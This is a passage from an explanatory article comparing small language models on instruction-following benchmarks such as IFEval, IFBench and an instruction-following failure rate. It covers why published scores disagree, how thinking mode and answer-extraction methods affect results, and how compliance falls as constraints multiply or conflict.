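| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5B | Liquid AI | 87.83 | 62.08 | 65.15 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | Liquid AI | 95.39 | 60.48 | 57.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | Liquid AI | 92.52 | 38.16 | 75.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | Qwen | 89.8 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | Liquid AI | 90.02 | 44.56 | 57.88 |
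| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | Liquid AI | 92.08 | 48.84 | 80.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | Qwen | 91.5 | 64.5 | 81.7 |

LFM3-1.7B has the highest IFEval and IFBench scores in the table with less than a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's parameters, but it trails that model by 17 points on GPQA Diamond. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Liquid AI found that LFM3-1.7B answered 7.07 percent of questions correctly, against 13.17 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 15.67 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. This reverses the pattern of 2024, when Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the knowledge but often broke simple constraints.

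As in 2024, Qwen's models trail a rival on instruction following, but the rival is now much smaller. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B is not weak by the standards of two years ago. Qwen also reports that the model scores 82.5 on MMLU-Pro and 54.5 on MultiChallenge, which tests instruction following in multi-turn conversations.

Parameter count is also a poor predictor of the other scores in the table. MiniCPM5-2B has less than a third as many parameters as Gemma 4 E4B, but it scores higher on IFBench and GPQA Diamond and lower on IFEval.

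Liquid AI sells the model it ranks first, so an outside check matters. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) tested 41 builds small enough for a phone. Each stored its parameters at 4 bits or fewer instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy somewhat. Among the models that ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B had the best IFBench score, 59 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B had the best GPQA Diamond score, 79 percent. Liquid AI ran the project's speed measurements, but Artificial Analysis ran the tests of ability, so the same split between instruction following and scientific knowledge appears in results that Liquid AI did not produce.

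A score of 59 percent is also slightly above the range of the Claude models' scores in May, though the settings differed. The IFBench score is good evidence that the 2.6B model can meet short, checkable constraints, but it is weak evidence of other abilities and doesn't show that the model is generally more capable than Claude Opus 4.7.

### Different scores for the same model

Liquid AI's and Qwen's scores for Qwen3.5-9B differ by only 0.6 points on IFEval and 1.3 on GPQA Diamond, but by 15.7 points, or about 47 prompts, on IFBench. The IFBench gap would be nearly four standard errors even if the two runs had used different prompts, and they presumably used the same ones, so their settings must have differed.

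Other published scores for the Qwen models widen the spread. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026) reproduces a score from Artificial Analysis with thinking turned on. The model page for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* has an earlier set of results. Another set appears in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, an August 2026 article about a model that also reads images.

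| Source of the IFBench score | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Dataconomy | – | 66.7 |
| Liquid AI, LFM2.5-2.6B page | 48.40 | 56.47 |
| Liquid AI, October table | 38.16 | 48.84 |
| Liquid AI, vision model article | 33.5 | – |

Qwen3.5-4B's highest score is almost 26 points above its lowest. Three of the four scores come from the same company, within about three months of each other.

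Artificial Analysis describes its settings more clearly than the other testers. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs 294 single-turn questions five times each and reports the loose prompt-level score. It uses temperature 0 for non-thinking models and 0.6 for thinking models, unless the developer recommends something else. It lets thinking models write as many tokens as their developer allows. Qwen's page recommends an output limit of 32,768 tokens for most queries and explains that the model thinks by default, but does not state which settings produced its IFBench figure or which of the four scores it is. Liquid AI's October table lists no settings.

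Liquid AI's *IFBench* describes how the company tests compressed builds. It runs all 300 prompts five times each at temperature 0.6 and uses loose prompt-level scoring. Artificial Analysis uses a similar protocol. If Liquid AI also used something similar in October, neither the temperature nor the scoring rule is likely to have caused the gap. Even a switch from loose to strict scoring would probably not account for the whole gap, since it lowered the IFEval scores of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S by only two to four points.

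Thinking mode is a more likely cause. Liquid AI ran the image tests in its vision article with thinking turned off, and probably did the same for the article's text tests. On the text tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.5 on IFBench, not far below its October score of 38.16. But it scored 86.2 on IFEval, well below its October score of 92.52, so turning thinking off does not by itself reproduce the October results.

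A tight output limit with thinking turned on would fit both October figures better. A constraint such as "no commas" takes little reasoning, so the model would usually finish its IFEval answers within the limit. A rule about the length of every sentence can take pages of drafting and counting, which could use up the limit before the answer begins. This is a guess that only Liquid AI's records could confirm.

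The earlier table may also have mixed the two modes, though readers would assume that it compares models under the same conditions. Gemma 4 E4B has the same rounded scores there as in the vision article on IFBench (39.2) and Multi-IF (77.4), which suggests that Liquid AI reused results from runs without thinking. The scores for Qwen3.5-4B differ between the two pages, so that model probably ran in another mode.

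Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, has found similar disagreements on other benchmarks. It attributes them to differences in settings and notes that testers often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

The size of LFM3-1.7B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B on IFBench depends on which of these Qwen scores is used. The lead is 24 points in Liquid AI's October table, 8.5 points against Qwen's own figure and 6.3 against Artificial Analysis's, with a standard error of nearly 4 in each case. The smaller estimates are probably more accurate for a model with plenty of time to think, because developers know how to get the best from their own models and have less reason to take the same trouble with a rival's. Liquid AI's scores for its own LFM2.5-2.6B, 59.17 and 60.48, agree with the 59 percent that Artificial Analysis found, which makes Liquid AI's 73.03 for LFM3-1.7B more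 believable. LFM3-1.7B therefore probably follows new constraints better than Qwen3.5-9B, but by a modest margin.

### What thinking adds and what it costs

A model writes its answer one token at a time and can't revise it, so without thinking mode it has to get the length of every sentence right on the first attempt. In thinking mode, it can draft, count and correct before it starts the answer.

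Pyatkin and colleagues found some evidence that training a model to reason before answering helps it follow new instructions. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason, starting from the pretrained model, and another starting from the instruction-tuned model. The reasoning version scored about the same as the other on IFEval (87.8 versus 89.1) but higher on IFBench (53.7 versus 45.9). Because the starting points also differed, reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

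The version without the reasoning format also scored much higher on IFBench when the task was to rewrite an existing answer, with 71.7 in that multi-turn setting compared with 45.9 in the single-turn setting. The two settings use different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.5, apparently without thinking, while Qwen's own score for the model is 59.2, about 26 points higher. Different testers produced the two scores, so the real effect of thinking could be much smaller.

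Thinking also produces a lot of output. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 9B model used about 260 million output tokens on the firm's general tests, compared with 98 million for the 27B model in the same family. In the phone tests, with thinking on for both models, Qwen3.5-9B used 74.5 million tokens and Gemma 4 E4B used 5.2 million, though their average scores were within two points of each other.

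Because a phone's memory limits how much a model can write, Artificial Analysis capped output at 16,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B reached that cap in 29 percent of its attempts across the five tests. It scored no higher on IFBench than LFM2.5-2.6B, which scored 59 percent, although Qwen3.5-9B had reached 66.7 at full precision with a higher cap. Compression may account for some of that loss.

The way software separates a model's reasoning from its answer can change a score even more than the output limit does. On a discussion page for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, outside testers reported three runs of Qwen3.5-4B on IFStruct, an instruction-following test that Liquid AI publishes. The runs used the same weights and random seeds, and differed only in the thinking setting and how the software found the start of the answer. They scored 86.00, 61.50 and 16.00. Liquid AI had published a score of 36.25 for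 Qwen3.5-4B, and in October it published 87.05, close to the highest of the three. The earlier score was probably due more to a fault in the set-up than to a weakness in the model.

When Artificial Analysis limited each model to the text it could generate in 60 seconds on the iPhone, the ranking changed again. The average score over all five tests, including IFBench, fell from 61 to 14 for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking and from 63 to 38 for LFM2.5-2.6B. Gemma 4 E4B without thinking averaged 44. Anyone who needs replies within a minute should look for scores measured under that limit, or run IFBench with the same phone, build and thinking setting as their users.

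## Telling failure to follow apart from failure to know

IFEval and IFBench mostly check form, so they can't show whether a model that fails a task lacks the knowledge or didn't follow the instruction. Researchers can tell these apart by giving a model the same item twice and changing only the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina used this method to show that the smallest Qwen3.5 models kept choosing the correct quiz option when told to pick a wrong one. A format failure can also look like ignorance. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025), one 8B model scored 65 percent on a knowledge test when the options were labeled with ordinary numbers and 3 percent when they were labeled with Roman numerals.

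### One item, two instructions

Farajidizaji and Raina wrote a normal and an altered instruction for each of three tasks. For four-option quiz questions, the altered instruction is to choose an incorrect option. For short texts that are positive or negative, it is to give the opposite of the true sentiment. For arithmetic word problems, it is to give twice the correct answer.

They scored both versions against the original correct answer, so under the altered instruction a "correct" answer is a failure. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), counts these failures only among items that the model solves normally:

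IFFR = (items answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (items answered correctly under the normal instruction)

Here are two invented models on the same 100 quiz questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the normal instruction | 80 | 40 |
| Of those, still correct when told to pick a wrong option | 60 | 30 |
| Of the other items, correct when told to pick a wrong option | 4 | 12 |
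| All "correct" answers under the altered instruction | 64% | 42% |
| IFFR | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The two models fail to follow the altered instruction equally often on questions they can answer. Model B has fewer "correct" answers under that instruction (42 percent, versus 64 percent for the other model) only because it can answer fewer of the questions, and the IFFR removes this effect.

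The correction also matters in the real data. Qwen3.5-27B misjudged about 10 percent of the texts in one sentiment dataset. When it reversed a misjudgement, as the prompt required, it gave the true label, which looks like a failure to follow the instruction. Under the altered instruction, 9.99 percent of its answers matched the true label, but its IFFR was only 2.74.

An IFFR of zero doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, because the measure counts only a repeat of the original answer as a failure. In the arithmetic task, if a model should return 24 instead of 12 but returns 17, that doesn't count as a failure. Picking letters at random in the quiz would give an IFFR of about 25 percent, and picking labels at random in the two-way sentiment task would give 50 percent.

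### Results from 0.8B to 27B

The study tests five Qwen3.5 models on nine datasets of 180 to 3,276 items each. Every task has three wordings of each instruction. The shortest altered quiz instruction is to answer incorrectly, while the longest is to determine the correct option, not select it, and select an incorrect one instead. Each cell below gives normal accuracy and then IFFR, both as percentages averaged over the three wordings.

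| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiz** | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle | 70.15 / 95.72 | 81.11 / 97.97 | 90.62 / 80.74 | 92.76 / 25.09 | 95.01 / 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.95 / 79.75 | 80.29 / 92.06 | 91.73 / 36.06 | 94.54 / 20.06 | 97.51 / 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.47 / 70.63 | 72.60 / 83.64 | 86.07 / 30.80 | 91.87 / 15.73 | 96.87 / 1.38 |
| **Sentiment** | | | | | |
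| Multi-class Sentiment | 88.08 / 95.71 | 89.80 / 89.80 | 90.03 / 29.45 | 89.34 / 20.04 | 90.24 / 2.74 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.46 / 93.57 | 84.55 / 84.14 | 89.09 / 36.83 | 90.43 / 49.92 | 92.03 / 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 93.40 / 97.67 | 96.78 / 94.06 | 94.75 / 32.54 | 93.91 / 57.29 | 99.49 / 2.38 |
| **Arithmetic** | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 27.04 / 60.83 | 39.81 / 24.21 | 71.27 / 25.23 | 80.66 / 4.19 | 93.61 / 5.61 |
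| Calc-asdiv-a | 35.36 / 60.14 | 55.31 / 24.18 | 88.51 / 29.73 | 80.05 / 6.31 | 97.10 / 1.41 |
| MultiArith | 8.70 / 60.69 | 5.93 / 21.51 | 48.33 / 19.91 | 78.33 / 5.19 | 97.04 / 17.73 |

The split is clearest on RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions for middle-school students. The 2B model answered 81.11 percent of the questions correctly. When the prompt asked for a wrong option, it still gave the correct one on 97.97 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. The 9B model was only about 12 points more accurate, but its IFFR was 25.09 percent. Choosing letters at random would give about the same rate, so this figure alone can't show that the 9B model followed the instruction. The 27B model's IFFR of 4.15 percent is far below chance, which shows that it did follow the instruction.

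IFFR doesn't fall steadily with size, though. The 0.8B model had a lower rate than the 2B model on all three quiz datasets. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason, since a lucky answer may be easier to dislodge than a known one. If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know, about a quarter of the 0.8B model's correct answers on OpenBookQA were lucky, compared with an eighth of the 2B model's.

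On two of the sentiment datasets, the 9B model did worse than the 4B model. The 9B model's average IFFR on FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, was 57.29, with a standard deviation of 47.46 across the three wordings. Because no rate can exceed 100, one wording must have given an IFFR below 7 and the other two at least 65, so the average doesn't describe any of the three results well.

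The arithmetic results also don't fit the explanation that small models simply ignore instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina write that the IFFR of the two smallest models approaches 100 percent, and they include doubling among their examples. But in arithmetic it was about 60 percent for the 0.8B model and 21 to 24 percent for the 2B model. The 2B model solved about 141 of the 355 MAWPS problems when asked normally, and it repeated the original answer on about 34 of those when told to double it. The study doesn't report how many of the rest it doubled correctly. On MultiArith, the 2B model solved only about 11 of 180 problems, so its IFFR there depends on two or three answers per wording and means very little.

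### Disobedience or a missing skill

A high IFFR could mean that a model can change its answer but doesn't when asked. It could also mean that the model can't solve the problem and change the answer without writing anything in between. Farajidizaji and Raina caution that their metrics don't show why a model fails, and their set-up makes the second explanation plausible. They turned thinking off. For the quiz and sentiment tasks, they read the model's preference among the permitted letters or labels at the first position of the reply, so the model had to find the correct answer and replace it in a single step. For arithmetic, they had the model write a reply but told it not to explain.

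Small models are poor at silent two-step work like this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters with a very simple prompt that gives three people's birth years, says who else was born in the same years, and asks for one of those other people's birth year. Every model scored at least 99.1 percent when one step was enough. With two steps, most stayed near the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B could not silently combine two invented facts they had learned in training, though they could succeed when one of the facts was real. Much stronger models also often fail such questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that when models had to reply at once, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step factual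 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent.

The arithmetic scores in the Qwen3.5 study fit this explanation. The 2B model solved 55 percent of the Calc-asdiv-a problems but only 6 percent of the MultiArith ones, which typically need more than one operation. If the model can't handle a second operation under the normal instruction, it may not be able to double the result either.

But a missing skill can't explain every failure. Reversing a two-way label is probably easier than looking up two facts in a row, and with one of the wordings on FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model did it in a single step almost every time. With the other two wordings it usually didn't, so whether it used the skill depended on how the request was worded. The 2B model is harder to judge. On RACE-Middle, its IFFR varied by less than a point across wordings, and none of them worked. It could have complied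 three times in four by picking a letter at random, without knowing the answer, so the altered instruction had almost no effect on its output. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have completed the first step and been unable to carry out the second.

The obvious test is to let the model write before it answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) comes close to this for larger models. Its 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, go against what models usually learn in instruction tuning, for example by asking for deliberate typos or code without comments. Another language model grades the replies. On one of the eight prompt types, which asks for deliberately wrong answers, the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that answers directly scored 14.34 in English and 6.45 in Chinese, while the thinking version scored 57.35 and 93.19. The two versions also had different training, so thinking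 may not account for the whole difference, but much of the failure seems to disappear when a model can work in writing before it answers.

Thinking before answering doesn't reliably help. GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before answering, scored only 32.62 and 13.62 on the same prompts. On English prompts with a faulty question, where the model should point out the fault, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 11.11, against 27.04 for the direct version. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which compares the two modes on IFEval for Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, also reports that thinking can improve or worsen results. *Inverse IFEval* includes no model as small as those at issue here, although Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

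*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested small models and had them reason in writing before answering. The models answered questions from five knowledge and reasoning tests and had to give the correct answer in an altered form, such as in capitals, spelled backwards, or increased by one if it was a number. Compared with naming the correct option, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 90.5 percent of its score on average, the 7B version 56.5 percent and the 72B version 37.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 67.7 percent and GPT-4o 36.2 percent. Some of these changes are hard in themselves, since a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens may be unable to spell a word backwards. But the Llama model lost 9 points even when it only had to write out the text of the correct option instead of its letter.

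Murthy and colleagues also sorted the errors automatically. Before grading, they listed the wrong outputs that each kind of failure would produce. Suppose the correct option is "Oslo", another option is "Bergen", and the prompt asks for the answer in capital letters. "Oslo" is an instruction error, "BERGEN" is a knowledge error, and "Bergen" is both. A program can check for these outputs without a human or model judge. This method classified about 80 percent of the errors, and the team suspects that the rest were mostly more serious failures to follow the instruction.

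Earlier studies also found that models have difficulty overriding a usual answer. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models with examples whose labels were swapped, and the large models followed the swap while the small ones kept to the usual meaning. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) had models reason in writing on swapped labels, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than guessing.

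This evidence supports only the claim that, without written reasoning, Qwen3.5 models of 2B and below rarely replace a familiar answer with its opposite, and the 4B and 9B models do so under some wordings but not others. Running the same items on the same models with thinking turned on would show how much of the failure is a missing skill. Until someone does that, an IFFR near 98 is a good reason not to use the 2B model without thinking for work that needs such reversals, but it doesn't establish that the model would fail if it could write out the steps.

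### Format failures inside a knowledge score

Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions, varying only whether the options were labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. They told the models to reply with only the label, and counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the correct label.

| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 models | 42.16 | 63.06 | 32.62 |
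| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.70 | 44.65 | 39.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.12 | 62.68 | 21.25 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.03 | 64.37 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.35 | 70.80 | 67.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.10 | 65.38 | 2.93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.48 | 80.60 | 8.40 |

Judged by the first column alone, Llama-3.1-8B seems to know little more than a random guesser, who would score 25. In the second column, it is within about five points of Qwen2.5-7B. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the 1B Llama model was far more consistent than the 70B one (which Lim and Lim tested on only 5 percent of the questions). The pattern also doesn't match IFEval, which tests instructions such as word limits and bans on commas. The Qwen team's own figures put Llama-3.1-8B ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on that benchmark, so a model can follow such instructions well and still fail to reply with a single letter.

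The instruction did affect some models. When Lim and Lim removed it but kept the questions and labelled options, Qwen2.5-7B lost 32.52 points with letters and 41.64 with Roman numerals, but only 1.21 with ordinary numbers. So its steady scores depended partly on following the instruction. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve scores across the models on MMLU-Pro, although it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score with letters by 26.56 points.

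Another experiment removed the contents of the options and kept only the labels. Knowledge can't help here, and a model that always replied with one of the four labels should score about 25 percent. The 17 models tested averaged 23.34 with numbers, 13.90 with letters and 12.97 with Roman numerals. A score of 13.90 suggests that only a little over half of the replies were a bare letter. The blank options probably don't explain the lower scores, even though a model could sensibly point out that they are blank or answer in words, because the options were just as blank with numbers and most models complied then.

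A more serious objection is that exact matching fails replies for harmless extra text. A reply of "B. Kidney" fails when the correct label is B, although any reader would understand it. Lim and Lim's analysis of replies on MMLU-Pro shows that extra text was not the main problem for some models. When the prompt asked for letters, only 15.00 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were valid letters, but the share of valid replies rose to 91.04 percent when they also accepted numbers. So this model usually failed by replying with a number where the prompt required a letter, which is a real violation. Accepting numbers did not change Phi-3-mini's share of valid replies, which stayed near zero. Its replies must have contained something else, possibly the correct letter followed by an explanation, so its scores of almost zero may greatly overstate the problem.

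All the models also ran with weights compressed to 4 bits. Such compression can leave knowledge almost intact, and it lowered Qwen3-14B's MMLU score by only 0.7 points in a test from *Inference for Reasoning Models*. But neither source compares how well a model follows a label format before and after compression, so the full-precision versions might do better than the results in the table.

### How the grader finds the answer

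Exact matching suits a business whose software accepts only a bare label. Most knowledge tests are meant to be more forgiving and involve searching the reply for an answer, so the score depends on the search method.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* used three rules to find the final answers in the same saved replies from Qwen3-8B to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, so the differences in accuracy came entirely from the grader. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59 percent, almost 36 points below the highest score, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

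Answers are harder to extract from reasoning models' replies, which are long and vary in form. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro in several ways. Searching its replies for a strict pattern gave 15.7 percent. When they told the model to put only the letter in an answer field and searched for that field, it scored 45.8 percent. Their own method, which gives the model its earlier reasoning and has it continue from "Answer:", gave 72.0 percent. The prompts differed slightly, but much of the gap between 45.8 and 72.0 probably comes from answers that the model had worked out but not put in the required form.

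Whether an answer in the wrong form should count depends on the purpose of the test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) deliberately marks a reply as wrong when its program can't find an answer in it, because this partly reflects instruction following. That is reasonable, but the score then combines instruction following with knowledge, and a reader who takes it as a measure of knowledge alone will underrate some models. Reporting the share of replies in the required form alongside the accuracy found by a more lenient search would separate the two abilities.

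Reading the model's preference at the first position, as Farajidizaji and Raina did for the quiz, avoids the search, but *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this preference can differ from the answer the model goes on to write. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Look at the Text* that when the two disagree, the written answer is more robust to changes in the question. The method can also fail outright. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-14B scored between 75 and 77 percent on MMLU by three other methods but 21.10 percent by a first-position reading with a chat template. First-position readings and written answers differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

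Such a breakdown doesn't seem to have occurred in the Qwen3.5 study, since its models scored well under the normal instruction. But the small models might still have followed the altered instruction more often than their first-position preferences suggest if they had been allowed to write freely.

Repeating the paired test with written answers would require care. Jo and colleagues found that rules that search a reply for its answer often fail on questions that ask for the incorrect option, because the model discusses the correct option in its reasoning and the rule records that as the answer. Similarly, if a model is asked to double 12 and writes "24 (2 × 12)", a rule that takes the last number records 12 and counts a compliant reply as a failure. A tester can catch most such errors by removing the reasoning before the search and reading a sample of the replies marked as failures.

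## Testing many instructions, long prompts and several turns

A business that builds an assistant usually puts all its rules into one system message. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, whereas an IFEval prompt has at most three constraints. Many real rules also concern tone, subject matter or procedure, which no short program can check. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave each of 13 leading models 600 customer queries with rules of this kind. A language model grader counted 660 violations (1.1 per reply) for the best model, GPT-5, and 1,330 (2.2 per reply) for the worst.

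### How failures multiply

If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

A model that meets 95 percent of constraints would break at least one in almost two-thirds of its replies to a prompt with 20 constraints. To meet all 20 in 95 percent of replies, it would have to meet each one 99.7 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to a chain of steps that must all succeed.

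The success rate on single constraints can also be estimated from the success rate on whole prompts. The survey in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that even the best model tested on *AGENTIF* fully follows fewer than 30 percent of the prompts. The prompts have an average of 11.9 constraints each, so this corresponds to meeting a single constraint about 90 percent of the time.

In real results, failures cluster slightly in the same replies. In Jiang and colleagues' IFEval run, the model met 77.58 percent of the constraints and passed 70.24 percent of the prompts. The prompts average 1.54 constraints, so independence would give a pass rate of about 0.7758 to the power 1.54, or 67.6 percent. Allowing for the mix of prompts with one, two and three constraints raises the prediction to between 68.2 and 69.2 percent. The model therefore passed about 6 to 11 more prompts than independence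 predicts. IFEval can't show much clustering, because at least 248 of its 541 prompts have only one constraint.

Failures cluster in the same replies for several reasons. Two constraints may depend on the same feature of the output, so that a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to sentences. Something may also spoil the whole reply, such as an output limit that cuts it off. Some prompts are also harder than others. Suppose a model meets each constraint 90 percent of the time on easy prompts and 10 percent of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Its average is 50 percent, which would predict meeting two constraints together 25 percent of the time. The true figure is 41 percent, the average of 81 and 1 percent.

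Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured whether failures cluster in 15 large models, using prompts with 1 to 12 constraints that were checked by a program. The average correlation between two failures was only 0.067, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that shared a feature such as the sentence count.

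In the pooled results, the constraints look much less independent of one another. With eight constraints per prompt, the models met 41 percent of individual constraints and all eight in 5.7 percent of replies. If the constraints were independent, the models would have met all eight in less than 0.1 percent of replies (0.41 to the power 8). Most of that difference probably comes from averaging very unequal models, since GPT-5.5 passed 64.2 percent of all prompts and Kimi K2.6 passed 7.2 percent. A few models also seem to have lost whole replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4 percent both for single constraints and for complete prompts, which is hard to explain if it usually broke one or two rules at a time. The output budget may be partly responsible, since Vasileva found that it affected results.

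### Adding instructions to the same task

IFEval can't isolate the effect of extra constraints, because its prompts with three constraints also have different tasks from its prompts with one. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) kept the task fixed. It took 216 tasks from IFEval, such as writing a blog post about sleep, and added between one and ten instructions that a program could check to each, leaving out combinations that conflict. The last column of the table below is the independence prediction, calculated from the column before it.

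| Model | All met, 1 instruction | All met, 5 | All met, 10 | Each met, with 10 given | Predicted all met, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 80% | 8% | 0% | 55% | 0.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 82% | 32% | 2% | 72% | 3.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 91% | 37% | 4% | 74% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% | 19.7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% | 81.7% |

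The predictions are close only because they use success rates measured with all ten instructions in the prompt. Gemma2-9B followed a single instruction 91 percent of the time, which would predict a ten-instruction score of 39 percent (0.91 to the power 10), almost ten times its real score. Across models, Harada and colleagues found that multiplying rates measured one instruction at a time missed the true ten-instruction score by 34 points on average, compared with 2 points for rates measured with all ten present. Testing each rule of a system message separately will therefore greatly overestimate how often a model follows all of them.

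As the number of instructions rose from one to ten, the success rate on each instruction fell most for the smallest model, Gemma2-2B. It dropped 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for Gemma2-9B and 9 for GPT-4o. But the drop didn't depend only on size. Llama3.1-8B lost only 10 points, though from a lower start, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 20 and ended level with models an eighth of its size. Reasoning before answering seems to help more than extra parameters do. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, met all ten instructions 38 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The small models in the table date from 2024, so newer ones may well handle more instructions.

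An average can also hide one rule that a model almost never follows. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for Python functions that obeyed up to six style rules. With all six in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80 percent of the rules. If it met each rule independently at that rate, 26 percent of its replies would meet all six, but only 1 percent did. It kept lines to 79 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2 percent when there were five others. Llama3.1-8B and the Gemma2 models rarely followed the indentation rule, and met all six rules in 0 to 2 percent of replies. The share of functions that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as rules were added, so the models could still solve the problems.

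Testers can predict such a decline without trying every combination. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using only the number of instructions. When fitted to results for one to nine instructions, it predicted the score for ten to within 3 points on average, but the error was 15 points when they used only the results for one to five. About 50 tasks at each number of instructions were enough for a stable estimate.

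Adding constraints to a prompt reduces compliance with some kinds of constraint more than others. In Vasileva's tests, constraints on structure, such as the number of paragraphs, lost twice as much of their original success rate per added constraint as constraints on words and letters did. Models avoided a forbidden word in an average of 90 percent of replies, regardless of how many other constraints there were. A model only has to avoid a forbidden word at the points where it would otherwise use it, but it has to keep track of a count throughout the reply.

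The number of instructions a model can follow depends on what counts as one instruction. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of simple rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could make 95 percent of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov's paper also describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. Neither result shows that the same model could follow dozens of rules about length and layout.

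### Rules that conflict

Harada and Vasileva removed impossible combinations of instructions, but people who write system messages often don't. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, without removing impossible combinations. The average share of instructions followed was about 96 percent with one instruction, but with 20 it fell to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini.

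Conflicting instructions can cause several failures at once. One prompt gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, including one to return valid JSON. The model returned valid JSON, which made it impossible to add the required "Summary:" line, short title and heading for assumptions. It also broke a rule to use only lowercase letters.

Many of these prompts contained conflicting instructions, so no reply could have met them all. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others in the pool, and any set of 20 that includes it must contain at least seven of those nine. A model that returns JSON therefore loses at least 35 percent of its score, while one that ignores the JSON rule loses only the credit for that rule. Part of the gap between the three models may come from which of the conflicting instructions they followed. On programming tasks with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini almost matched Claude Sonnet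 4.6, at 44 percent.

Even compatible rules can clash in practice. Anand and Chattaraj studied 216 pairs of rules that a single reply could satisfy, and found that about 5 to 12 percent of the pairs failed together far more often than the two rules did alone. For example, no reply had both exactly five bullet points and a section for assumptions, though a reply could have both. This is consistent with Vasileva's low correlations because she screened her combinations heavily, and her program rejected about 98 percent of the candidates at 12 constraints. For an ordinary system message, it makes sense to look for impossible pairs first and then test the remaining rules together.

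### Long inputs

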